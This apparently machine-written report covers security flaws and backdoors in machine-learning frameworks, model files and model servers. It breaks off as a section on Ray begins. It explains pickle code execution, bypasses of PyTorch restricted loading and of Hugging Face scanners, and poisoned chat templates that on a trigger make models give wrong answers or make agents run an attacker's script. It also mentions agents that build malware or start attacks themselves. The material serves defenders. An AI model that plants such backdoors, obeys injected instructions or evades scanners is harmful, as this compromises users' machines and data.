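# Vulnerabilities and Backdoors in Machine-Learning Frameworks, and the Systemic Risk of AI-Run Cyberattacks

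## What learning frameworks are and how they can be attacked

A learning framework, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, is software for building, training and running machine-learning models. To make a chatbot or an image classifier, developers usually combine a framework with ready-made packages, and often with a model someone else has trained, then put the result behind a program that answers requests over a network. Much of this material comes from people the developers have never met. A flaw in a framework matters more than a flaw in one firm's website because the same code runs in many places, often on machines that hold private data, expensive chips and passwords to other systems.

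Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which reproduces advice from the two governments, defines machine-learning applications by their models, which are software components that let computers find patterns in data without a human programming the rules. The guidelines add that these systems face new types of vulnerability as well as existing cyber threats. The program that serves a model is an ordinary network program and can fail in the same ways as any other. The model's behaviour, however, comes from numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so an engineer can read all the source code and still not know what the model will do.

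### From training data to a user's answer

Suppose a parcel company wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about late deliveries. Its staff collect about a hundred thousand old chats and add a public dataset from the web. Cleaning programs remove names, drop duplicates and split the text into tokens, short pieces that each have a number.

The company's engineers then write the training code, perhaps a few hundred lines of Python. It specifies which data to read, which model to start from and how long to train. The code calls the learning framework to do almost all of the calculation.

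The framework stores data and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training, which determine what it does) as large arrays, works out how each weight should change, and sends the arithmetic to the graphics chips. For example, a simple model might have a single weight *w* and predict *wx* for an input *x*. If *w* is 2 and the training example is *x* = 3 with the correct answer *y* = 9, the model predicts 6, so the squared error (*wx* − *y*)² is 9. The slope of that error with respect to *w* is 2*x*(*wx* − *y*) = −18, so the error shrinks as *w* grows. The framework moves *w* a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, and the prediction rises to 6.54. In a large model, the framework does this for billions of weights at once, many thousands of times, and derives all the slopes automatically.

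The example changed the weight, so anyone who can choose training examples has some influence over the finished model, even without access to the company's computers.

When an engineer installs PyTorch, the installer fetches it from a package registry, a public download service such as PyPI for Python software. The installer also fetches the packages that PyTorch needs, and the packages that those need in turn. A request for one package can bring in dozens, and their code runs with the engineer's permissions on that machine.

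When training ends, the framework writes the weights to a model file. Seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. The company probably started with a general-purpose base model rather than random weights. It would have downloaded the model file from a public site such as Hugging Face and then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on its own chats. To use a model file, a program has to deserialize it, or turn it back into objects in memory. Some file formats hold only numbers and labels, while others can also hold instructions.

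A program called a model server, such as vLLM or llama.cpp's server, then loads the model file and waits for requests over a network. When a customer sends a question as text, the server splits it into tokens, runs them through the weights, picks a next token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Many servers also accept images or sound, so they need code to unpack complicated data from strangers.

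The customer sees only the application, which consists of a web page and a program behind it. The program looks up the parcel, combines the question and the delivery record into one text, sends that text to the model server and displays the reply. If the company also lets the model use software tools to change addresses or issue refunds, over many steps that the model plans itself, the assistant becomes an AI agent. An attacker who can steer the agent could then misuse those tools as well as make it give wrong answers.

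### Flaws, planted backdoors and AI in the attacker's hands

The phrase "AI attack" covers situations that have little in common, and people often mix them up.

A vulnerability is an unintended flaw in software that an attacker can use. For example, the programmer of a model server might forget to check that an image's actual size matches the size given in its header. An attacker could then upload an image with a false size, make the server write data into the wrong part of memory, and gain control of the program.

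A backdoor is planted on purpose, in either software or a model. In software, a thief might steal the password of a package's maintainer and publish a new version that secretly copies login details to the thief's machine. In a model, a backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a dishonest contractor might add a few hundred invented chats to the parcel company's training data so that the assistant approves any refund when the customer's message contains a certain odd phrase. The assistant handles every other message normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

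Attackers can also use AI as a tool, including against companies that have no AI models of their own. For example, a criminal could give an AI agent a list of a thousand companies and tell it to break into any that run an outdated mail server.

These cases call for different repairs. To fix the image flaw, the maintainers must correct the code and users must install the correction. After the tampered package, the company must remove the bad version and replace every password the thief could have copied. Neither repair would fix the refund trick, because the code has no error and the behaviour lies in the weights. Victims of the criminal's agent cannot repair it and can only close the openings it searches for.

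One attack can combine these categories. For example, an agent could find the image flaw, use it to reach the training machine and plant the poisoned chats there. Intent is also hard to infer from code. A malicious contributor can deliberately leave out a size check and later call it a mistake, and the program looks the same either way. Whether the flaw counts as a vulnerability or a software backdoor therefore sometimes depends on what investigators know about the contributor.

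Published catalogues of AI attacks set their scope differently, which makes their contents hard to compare. *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or alter its inputs and outputs. It includes data poisoning, the planting of chosen examples in training data, but excludes the theft of a model through a vulnerable network device, because the break-in itself is conventional. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) classifies attacks by the part of the system they harm. It groups poisoning and supply-chain tampering under damage to the integrity of models and data, and lists manipulation of a running system separately. Both schemes are sensible, but their counts of "AI attacks" are not directly comparable.

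### How defenders record, rate and repair flaws

When someone reports a vulnerability in a widely used program, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. The number refers to an entry in a public catalogue that names the affected product and briefly describes the flaw. Its main use is to ensure that everyone is talking about the same flaw. Projects that attract more scrutiny also collect more entries, so a long list of CVEs does not prove that a project is badly made.

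Many entries include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical. In version 3.1, which is still common in advisories, the base score combines impact and exploitability. Impact is how much an attacker could read, alter or shut down. Exploitability depends on whether the attack works over a network, how complex it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something first.

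A flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a program causes a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The standard assigns 0.56 to each of these losses, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or about 5.87. If the attack works over the network, is simple, and needs neither an account nor a victim's help, the exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum, rounded up to one decimal, is 9.8. If a victim must first open a file, the last factor drops from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score falls to 8.8. If the attack must also start on the victim's own machine, the score falls to 7.8. A flaw in an exposed model server can therefore score higher than one triggered by a malicious model file, even though both give the attacker full control.

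None of those inputs measures how often attackers use a flaw. The score measures how severe a flaw could be, and attackers may ignore one scored 9.8 for years while using one scored 7.5 every day. To learn which flaws attackers use, defenders need other sources, such as the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency.

Vulnerabilities with high scores often allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. This is worse than a leak of one file because the attacker can choose what to do next. On a model server, they might copy the weights, read customers' questions, use the chips for other work, or move on to a nearby database.

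A patch is a changed version of the software that removes the flaw. It protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before any fix is available is called a zero-day because the defenders have had zero days to repair it. Most organisations can do little about a zero-day beyond switching the program off or shielding it from the network. Once a patch is available, their protection depends on installing it before someone attacks.

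Systemic cyber risk is the risk that failures at many organisations occur together or spread, and disrupt a service that society depends on. Failures can occur together because the organisations run the same vulnerable framework. They can spread because one organisation's systems connect to another's, or because many firms rely on a single supplier that has stopped working. The number of organisations breached does not determine whether an incident is systemic. An intrusion at one payment processor could stop five hundred shops from selling anything, whereas stealing a customer list from each shop would amount to five hundred separate thefts.

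### "Defects and backdoors" in China's governance framework

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, includes several of these risks in an official list that it has revised every year since 2024. The list is part of a governance framework, which is a policy document rather than software. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has an entry titled "Risks of exploitation through defects and backdoors". It covers the programming interfaces, feature libraries and toolkits that developers use to design, train and verify models, as well as development interfaces and execution platforms. The committee writes that these may contain logical flaws and vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit, and that in some cases "backdoors can be intentionally embedded".

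That entry covers both accidental and deliberate weaknesses, but only those in software. TC260 lists backdoors in models under a separate heading, on the theft and tampering of parameters, and data poisoning under the risks from data. It lists the use of AI to find vulnerabilities and write malicious code under the risks of application. The committee thus separates much the same things as the parcel company's examples do, but spreads them over four places in its list.

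TC260's use of "supply chain" can mislead. In security, a supply-chain attack usually means one that reaches victims by tampering with software, models or data they obtain from others. The 2024 entry on supply-chain risk is about export restrictions that cut off chips, software and tools. TC260 comes closer to the security meaning only in the countermeasures, which advise considering the supply-chain security of software and data sources, tracking vulnerabilities and repairing them promptly.

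Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it kept the overall structure and added five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. The more important change for shared software concerned open models. The 2024 text already warned that flaws in a base model pass to the models built on it. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, say the revision contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from models whose weights anyone can download, including defects that spread and grow as users fine-tune them. The proposed remedy amounts to better assessment of how flaws spread, which they call unsatisfying. The guidance on deployment is more concrete. It includes vulnerability checks on third-party tools, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance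 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

The component security entry in the current version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), names AI development frameworks, along with computing frameworks, execution platforms, and libraries for calculation and communication. It also covers the skills, plug-ins and service interfaces that AI agents call. The committee now adds wrong configuration and poor reliability to its list of defects, vulnerabilities and backdoors. The framework also distinguishes attacks that people direct by instructing AI in plain language from attacks that agents start on their own while pursuing a legitimate task. In the second case there is no human attacker, so the agent is not simply an attacker's tool.

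The entries on toolkits and components name no products and give no incidents or frequencies, so they are evidence that the authorities take the danger seriously but not of how common it is. They are also not binding, although Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects regulators to use version 3.0 as a benchmark, according to an interview in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Practice lags behind the list. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still lacks routine professional testing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components.

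## Model files that run code when they are loaded

The parcel company's engineers download a base model from Hugging Face as a repository, a folder that can contain several model files, settings, a description and sometimes Python programs. They expect the model to consist of numbers, but the download can also bring a stranger's instructions onto the company's machine. Those instructions can be in a model file whose format allows them, in Python code beside the model file, or in the chat template, a small program that prepares each conversation for a language model.

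### How pickle rebuilds an object

Pickle is Python's built-in method for saving an object to a file. A trained model is an object made of other objects, such as layers, settings and arrays of weights. Pickle saves it as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When someone loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python follows these instructions in order and keeps the unfinished pieces on a stack. Some instructions add a number or a piece of text to the stack. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values from the stack. The object on top of the stack at the end is the model.

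The function calls have a legitimate purpose. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a library saves an array of weights as the name of a function that reads weights from disk, together with the name of the file to read. On loading, Python calls the function and gets the array back. But the interpreter accepts almost any function on the machine, so an attacker can write a file that names the function for running operating-system commands. Python will then run the attacker's command with the permissions of whoever opened the file. If the remaining instructions build a working model, the victim sees nothing unusual.

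Opening an untrusted pickle file is much the same as running an untrusted program. Researchers have warned about this since 2011. No patch can simply remove the danger, because pickle needs function calls to work.

People kept using pickle anyway. Kellas and colleagues surveyed model formats on Hugging Face ten times over about two years, counting only repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In the last survey, in March 2025, about 44.9% of 16,661 repositories still contained a pickle file. Users downloaded pickle-only repositories more than 400 million times a month. Pickle's share has probably fallen among large language models, whose makers now mostly publish in other formats, but it remains common for image and audio models.

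Formats other than pickle have this problem too. The security company HiddenLayer showed that a model saved with Keras, a library that runs on top of TensorFlow, could contain a Python function that ran when the model was loaded. Keras's developers began adding a safe mode to guard against this in December 2022. According to TensorFlow's security notes, its models are programs that may read and write files or send data over the network. When HiddenLayer reported test models that did some of this, Google declined to treat it as a security bug and advised users to run untrusted models in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine.

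### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's developers kept pickle but added a setting, `weights_only`. When it is on, the loader calls only a fixed list of functions that an ordinary file of weights needs.

The list leaves out functions that many harmless models need. Among 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found 219 (15.4%) with at least one model that needed a function not on the list. Many of those functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, responded by turning off the restriction in their own loading function. As a result, someone who loads a flair model the documented way loses the protection without choosing to.

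The restriction also had a flaw. PyTorch's documentation described it as safe, so the flaw affected people who were trying to load files safely. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, records that a malicious file could achieve remote code execution with the setting on, in every version up to 2.5.1. The flaw is numbered CVE-2025-32434 and has a severity of 9.3 under version 4 of the scoring system. According to a comment in Red Hat's bug tracker (2025), PyTorch still loaded files unsafely if they were in an old format based on tar archives, so an attacker only had to use that format.

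PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made restricted loading the default. By then, other software was relying on the flawed protection. The maintainers of vLLM, a model server, had fixed a similar vulnerability by turning on restricted loading with `weights_only`. Corgea's *Malicious model remote code execution fix bypass with PyTorch < 2.6.0* explains that this fix did not work with older versions of PyTorch, so operators who had updated vLLM remained exposed until they updated PyTorch too.

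There is little sign that attackers have used the flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) says it is not on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. This is weak evidence that no attacks occurred, because victims have no reason to report anything if the model loads normally.

Researchers have since found other ways past the restriction. CVE-2026-24747, published in January 2026, let a crafted file corrupt memory during restricted loading and potentially execute code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates its severity at 8.8. Version 2.10.0 fixes it, and CISA had recorded no exploitation by 30 January 2026, according to GCVE's entry of the same title (2026). Comparitech's *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?* reports that researchers at the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026 reached another memory flaw with the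 restriction on, using TorchScript, a PyTorch format that stores a model as a program. The restricted loader probably has more such flaws, because it is a complicated program that reads hostile input.

### Safetensors and file scanners

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in September 2022, avoids the problem by storing no instructions. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers in the arrays. The format has no way to name a function for the loader to call. Independent auditors have examined it and consider it secure.

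The safetensors format protects only the files that use it. Authors who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file in the repository for compatibility, and Kellas and colleagues counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads of repositories with both. People who fine-tune a safetensors model sometimes also upload a small pickle file with their training settings. The format also has no effect on behaviour hidden in the weights, because those weights are valid numbers.

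Scanners check a file for dangerous code before anyone loads it. Most look for functions on a list of forbidden names, whereas PyTorch uses a list of permitted ones. An attacker can evade these scanners by using a dangerous function that the list omits. According to the security company ReversingLabs, researchers at Checkmarx, another security company, did this with Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face runs on uploads.

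ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that exploited a simpler weakness. The pickle files were broken, and Picklescan could not scan broken files properly. Python could still run the harmful part, because it carries out a file's instructions in order and stops only when it reaches the damage. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, two other scanners on the site also found nothing wrong, but the files looked more like a test of the method than a real attack.

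Kellas and colleagues compared the two approaches on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. They included their own tool, PickleBall, which reads a machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions its models could need.

| Tool | Basis for its decision | Malicious models missed, of 84 | Harmless models flagged or blocked, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions in the file | 9 | 16 |
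| ModelTracer | Forbidden actions during loading | 40 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Fixed list of permitted functions | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Permitted functions for each library | 0 | 51 |

Unlike lists of forbidden functions, lists of permitted functions stopped every attack in the test, but they also blocked many more harmless models. PyTorch blocked 38% of the harmless models, compared with 15.4% in the wider sample, because those in the test came from libraries that add their own features. Earlier scans of Hugging Face had found 82 of the malicious models. The test doesn't include models that no scanner has ever caught, so the scanners' true miss rates may be higher.

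False alarms also make published totals hard to interpret. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, has reported about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of more than four million models, or about 1.3%. However, an issue can be a harmless function with a worrying name. For instance, Hugging Face's scanner warns about a flair model with over a million downloads, but Kellas and colleagues checked it by hand and found it harmless.

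### Repositories that bring their own Python code

A model repository can run malicious code on a user's computer even if its safetensors weights are harmless. Libraries such as Hugging Face's transformers contain the code for common model designs. The developer of a new design can add Python files to the repository, with a settings file that specifies which ones the library should use. The library runs these files only if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` setting, and it does so before reading any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes such a case, in which an AI agent had built the malicious models.

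Few users are equipped to make the judgement this setting requires. They would have to read the Python files and reread them whenever the author changed them. Many will simply follow the instructions on the model's page.

Some attacks rely entirely on those instructions. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a Python program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. Victims ran the program themselves, so no library setting could have stopped it. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though The Hacker News (2026) notes that someone had probably inflated the number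 to make the repository look trustworthy.

Users who left `trust_remote_code` off were not always safe either. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that the security company Zafran found flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models. The flaws let a model repository run its own code without the user's permission. Diffusers has roughly seven million downloads a month.

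These vulnerabilities arose because diffusers checked for custom code at one point in the program and loaded the code at another. The check failed whenever the two steps used different inputs. In CVE-2026-44827, which scored 8.8, the loader turned an empty setting into a filename and looked for a file of that name in the repository. The check did not cover that filename, so an attacker could put code in the file and diffusers would run it.

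CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers fetched the settings file to check it, then made a second request to download the model. If the repository's owner changed the settings between the two requests, the library approved the harmless version and ran the malicious one. The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds, and the attack worked only on a first download, which helps explain the lower score of 7.5. Zafran pointed out that the owner of a popular repository wouldn't need to target anyone in particular. The owner could swap the settings briefly, then restore them, and catch whichever users were downloading at that moment.

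CVE-2026-44513 covers three more variants, one of which skipped the check entirely for a copy of the model already on the user's disk. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March 2026, and Hugging Face released the fixed version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code, so the library now inspects the same code it runs. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, and Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged it.

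### Chat templates in GGUF files

People who run language models on their own computers mostly use GGUF, a format that packs the whole model into one file. The weights in these files are usually quantised, or rounded to fewer bits, so that the model fits into ordinary memory. Model makers tend to publish only the full-size weights, and volunteers produce the GGUF versions. A user therefore has to trust the volunteer as well as the maker.

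Besides the weights, the file holds a chat template. A language model reads one continuous text, so before every reply the template combines the system's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and marks who wrote what. The template is a short program in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops.

The first worry was that a template could break out of that language. In CVE-2024-34359, a Python package for running GGUF models executed templates without restrictions, so a template could run commands on the machine. The maintainers fixed this by running templates in a sandbox.

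A poisoned template works inside the sandbox and needs only the ordinary features of the template language. Pillar Security described the method in July 2025, and Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. If the user's latest message contains the trigger, the poisoned template inserts the attacker's instruction before the text that the original template would produce. Otherwise, it produces exactly what the original would, and the model behaves as usual. The user never sees the inserted instruction, but the model receives it as a system instruction, the kind it is trained to obey most. The attacker gets the effect of a model backdoor without changing the weights.

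Fogel and colleagues tested 18 open models with a poisoned template that instructed the model to give plausible wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared. They asked 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, using the clean or the poisoned template, with or without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the clean template and 15% with the poisoned template and the trigger together. The trigger alone, or the poisoned template alone, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. Asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model correctly answered the priesthood under normal conditions, but answered a career in medicine when triggered.

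The same method worked on AI agents, but less consistently. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, triggered agents carried out the attacker's goal in 69% of runs with the model GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, they did so in less than 1% of runs. Qwen3-8B often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, but it did not recognise the attack. All three are small models by late-2026 standards. Fogel and colleagues expect more capable models to be easier to exploit because they follow instructions more faithfully, but they found only a correlation, and a stronger model might also notice that an instruction is suspicious.

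Several poisoned files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded to Hugging Face passed its security scans. The scans search for malware and unsafe pickle instructions, and a template contains neither. Since a template is readable text, a company can extract it from the downloaded file and compare it with the model maker's original. It should use the downloaded file because Pillar Security found that a repository can display a clean template online and deliver a different one. The comparison also flags every template that a volunteer changed for a good reason. A scanner could instead look for the typical pattern, a test of the user's words followed by a new system instruction, but attackers can disguise it. The researchers informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running GGUF models, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the researchers published.

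### The Malspark scan of November 2026

Real attacks of this kind were found in late November. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a scan run for the open-source project Malspark that covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that 226,310 of these repositories held GGUF files. The scan found five malicious repositories from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November.

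One account, Mir2k, offered two models advertised as free of the usual refusals. It had attached an 11 MB Windows program after the last array of weights in each file. The models still ran normally, because GGUF software reads only the positions that the header lists. (The safetensors loader would have rejected such a file, because it requires the arrays to fill the file exactly.) KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the program could steal browser passwords and record keystrokes, the screen and the webcam, and that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model with nine billion weights, like one of these two, exceeds that limit even at four bits per weight, when it takes up about 4.5 GB.

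Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates on 22 and 24 November, then on 26 November replaced the templates with ones that made the model begin every answer with a command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted and started the program hidden in the model file.

The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. When a user's message contained a very common phrase, its templates inserted a false system instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not obtain a copy of the script, so what it did is not publicly known.

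The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, as the text makes clear. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of them to Mir2k and 482 to timdedid. The number of infected machines is unknown. Loading a Mir2k file did not start the program, and anyone who downloaded the file before 26 November received the program without the template that activated it. The count also excludes copies on other sites. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found one of the files still available on Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads.

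The figure of five in 3.27 million counts only malicious GGUF models, so it does not measure how common harmful pickle files or Python programs are. The scanning tool inspects files without running the models, so it cannot detect behaviour in the weights. The scan also covered only what was public on a single day. Mir2k had already created twelve more repositories, still empty, named after models that people were expecting. *Canary*, an anonymous and undated audit, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, about six times Malspark's rate. Its count includes templates that only suppress content, which may explain part of the difference.

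Even if five is right, malicious repositories this rare are difficult to scan for. Suppose that a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the 226,305 clean GGUF repositories. It would raise about 226 false alarms, and only 2% of its 231 warnings would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one in 45,000. ModelScan's false-alarm rate in the pickle test was 6.3%, which would mean about 14,000 false alarms on this many repositories.

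Whether 231 alarms are too many depends on who has to deal with them. Hugging Face's staff could check them all in about a working week, at ten minutes each. A user who has learned that such warnings are nearly always wrong will probably ignore one. The platform could reduce the work further for templates by reviewing each distinct text once. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates across roughly 180,000 GGUF repositories.

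## Programming flaws in frameworks and model servers

A model file that passes every scanner can still crash the machine that loads it or let an attacker take it over, because the code that processes the file's numbers may be flawed. Much of that code is written in C++, and many of its worst flaws are mistakes about how much memory an array takes up.

*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) describes PyTorch and TensorFlow as stacks of layers. A developer calls a Python function, for example to multiply two arrays. A layer called a binding converts the Python values and passes them to a kernel, a C++ routine that does the arithmetic. One operation may have several kernels, such as one for ordinary processors and one for graphics chips.

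C++ is much faster than Python, partly because it normally doesn't check that a list item exists before using it. If a program tries to use the tenth item of a six-item list, Python stops with an error, while C++ uses whatever is in memory where the tenth item would be. The kernel's author therefore has to write the check by hand.

### When a tensor's declared size is wrong

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The framework stores it as a block of bytes, with a description of its shape and the type of number it holds. A tensor with 2 rows and 3 columns of four-byte numbers needs 24 bytes. To find the number in row *i* and column *j*, counting from zero, the kernel goes to byte 4 × (3*i* + *j*) of the block. The last number, in row 1 and column 2, starts at byte 20.

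Suppose a request declares this shape but supplies only four numbers, for which the framework sets aside 16 bytes. A kernel that relies on the declared shape will also read or overwrite the next eight bytes (16 to 23), which hold other data, perhaps part of another customer's question. To prevent this, the kernel only has to compare the size that the shape implies with the number of bytes that arrived.

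That comparison can also fail. A shape of 65,536 by 65,536 has 4,294,967,296 elements, which is one more than the largest whole number that fits in 32 bits. A kernel that counts in 32 bits therefore gets 0, accepts the tensor as empty, and may then try to process four billion elements that don't exist. A negative position such as −1 also passes a test for "less than six", even though it lies before the start of the block.

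The consequences of a memory error depend on which bytes the program accesses and what it does with them. Often the program crashes, because the operating system stops it for accessing memory not assigned to it. Divisions by zero, endless loops and failed internal checks likewise only make a program stop or hang. An attacker can still keep a service offline by repeating the request that triggers the flaw after each restart.

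Reading outside the block can leak private data. Writing outside it is more dangerous, because the attacker may be able to overwrite the stored address of the next function to run and take control of the program. Modern operating systems make this harder by placing a program's parts at random addresses, so attackers often need a leak first to learn those addresses. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a flaw that lets anyone on the network crash a server scores 7.5, and one that lets them take control of it scores 9.8.

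### Three studies of framework flaws

In *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017), Xiao, Li and colleagues examined Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, the predecessor of PyTorch. They mainly used fuzzing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs and records which ones make it fail. They found dozens of flaws, 15 of which received CVE numbers. All 15 were in packages that the frameworks depend on, including 11 in OpenCV, a library for reading and processing images. Caffe had about 127,000 lines of its own code but relied on 137 other packages.

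An attacker could reach such flaws through the input to a finished application, the training data or a model file. Xiao and colleagues also noticed that frameworks and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, so a poisoned training image could look harmless to the person checking it.

The researchers listed crashes or stalled programs as the threat from 12 of the 15 flaws. For example, a loop in the numerical package NumPy never ended when it received an empty array, so a crafted sound file could hang a sample TensorFlow application that classifies city noises. A far more serious flaw was in how OpenCV read BMP images. It set aside 1,024 bytes for an image's colour table but took the number of colours from the image itself. The researchers used an image that declared too many colours to overwrite memory and make a Caffe sample program open a remote shell, a command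 line that an attacker can use over the network. They also suggested that attackers could overwrite a classifier's answer, but did not report doing so themselves.

Fuzzing tools usually favour inputs that make a program run code it has not run before. This helps little inside a neural network, where Xiao and colleagues found that almost every image follows the same path through the layers. That may be why they list so many flaws in image readers and none in kernels.

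IvySyn, Christou and colleagues' tool, tests the kernels directly. It runs the framework's own tests until they reach a kernel, then calls that kernel repeatedly with altered values. Because C++ code declares the type of every argument, the tool can produce valid but strange inputs. Earlier tools needed an expert to describe what each function accepts. When a kernel crashes, IvySyn writes a short Python program that causes the same crash through the framework's public functions. In one case, a TensorFlow function that measures how much two sequences differ received huge negative numbers and wrote to memory outside its arrays.

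IvySyn helped the developers of TensorFlow and PyTorch find and fix 61 previously unknown flaws, and led to 39 CVEs. It does not test whether an attacker could exploit a crash to take control. Its Python programs are also limited evidence of a security risk, since anyone who can already run Python on a machine has little need for a memory error. A kernel flaw matters when an application passes untrusted input to the kernel, as a cloud service built on TensorFlow might.

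In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied flaws that developers had already fixed. They searched accepted code changes in five projects, up to 10 January 2023, for words such as "overflow", "crash" and "validate". Two of them read and labelled the results by hand. They counted 3,049 vulnerabilities, while the official catalogue had 443 entries for the same projects.

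| Project | Vulnerabilities counted by Lai and colleagues | Official CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 2,154 | 407 |
| OpenCV | 563 | 35 |
| PyTorch | 217 | 1 |
| Caffe | 70 | 0 |
| Keras | 45 | 0 |

TensorFlow was the only one of the five whose maintainers published security advisories, so the CVE column partly reflects how well each project kept records. Many of the 3,049 in the larger total may be of no use to an attacker, because the search terms also catch ordinary bugs. One of the study's examples is a change to Keras that prevents a division by zero in a standard calculation.

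Lai and colleagues sorted the causes of the flaws into seven groups. The largest, with 950 cases, is poor control of memory, tensors and other resources. Wrong calculations account for another 418. The other groups are errors in parallel processing, missing protection, unhandled special cases, unchecked inputs or outputs, and breaches of coding rules. Judging by the percentages in the study, about a third of all the flaws are specific to machine learning. Of these, 69% came from failing to check a tensor's size, shape, type or other properties, as in the two-by-three example, and 28% came from failing to check a setting such as the batch size.

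Each missing check takes only a line or two to add, but developers first have to find where it belongs. Testers of ordinary software usually know what the right output is, but a model's output depends on its data and training, so they may not notice when a number is wrong. Some failures appear only on certain graphics chips or when a machine has several of them. Recognizing others requires mathematical knowledge, such as how an algorithm should converge.

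Outside packages also make flaws harder to fix. OpenCV's developers had to repair one incompatibility with an Intel plug-in twice, because their first patch made the program much slower and could produce wrong results. Lai and colleagues also found that many patches describe only the symptom, so reviewers struggle to judge whether the developer has fixed the cause.

### Why model servers are easier to attack

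An attacker can exploit a kernel flaw only if some application passes the attacker's data to that kernel. A model server is easier to reach because it receives messages over a network. OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp's ordinary web server, with a severity score of 8.8. The server took a number from the user's request without checking whether it was negative. A negative value could make the server write outside its memory once the conversation filled the available space.

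The messages between servers can be an even easier target. A large model may not fit on one machine, so developers spread it over several, which constantly exchange data and commands. The developers of Ray, LMCache and llama.cpp's RPC server expected only trusted machines on the network and did not require a login. An attacker who reaches such a service may not need a memory error, because the service may run commands as part of its normal work.

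### Ray and the ShadowRay attacks

Ray, which the company Anyscale maintains, is a framework that spreads Python and machine-learning work over a cluster of machines. Users send jobs to the cluster through a dashboard, and a job can be any program.

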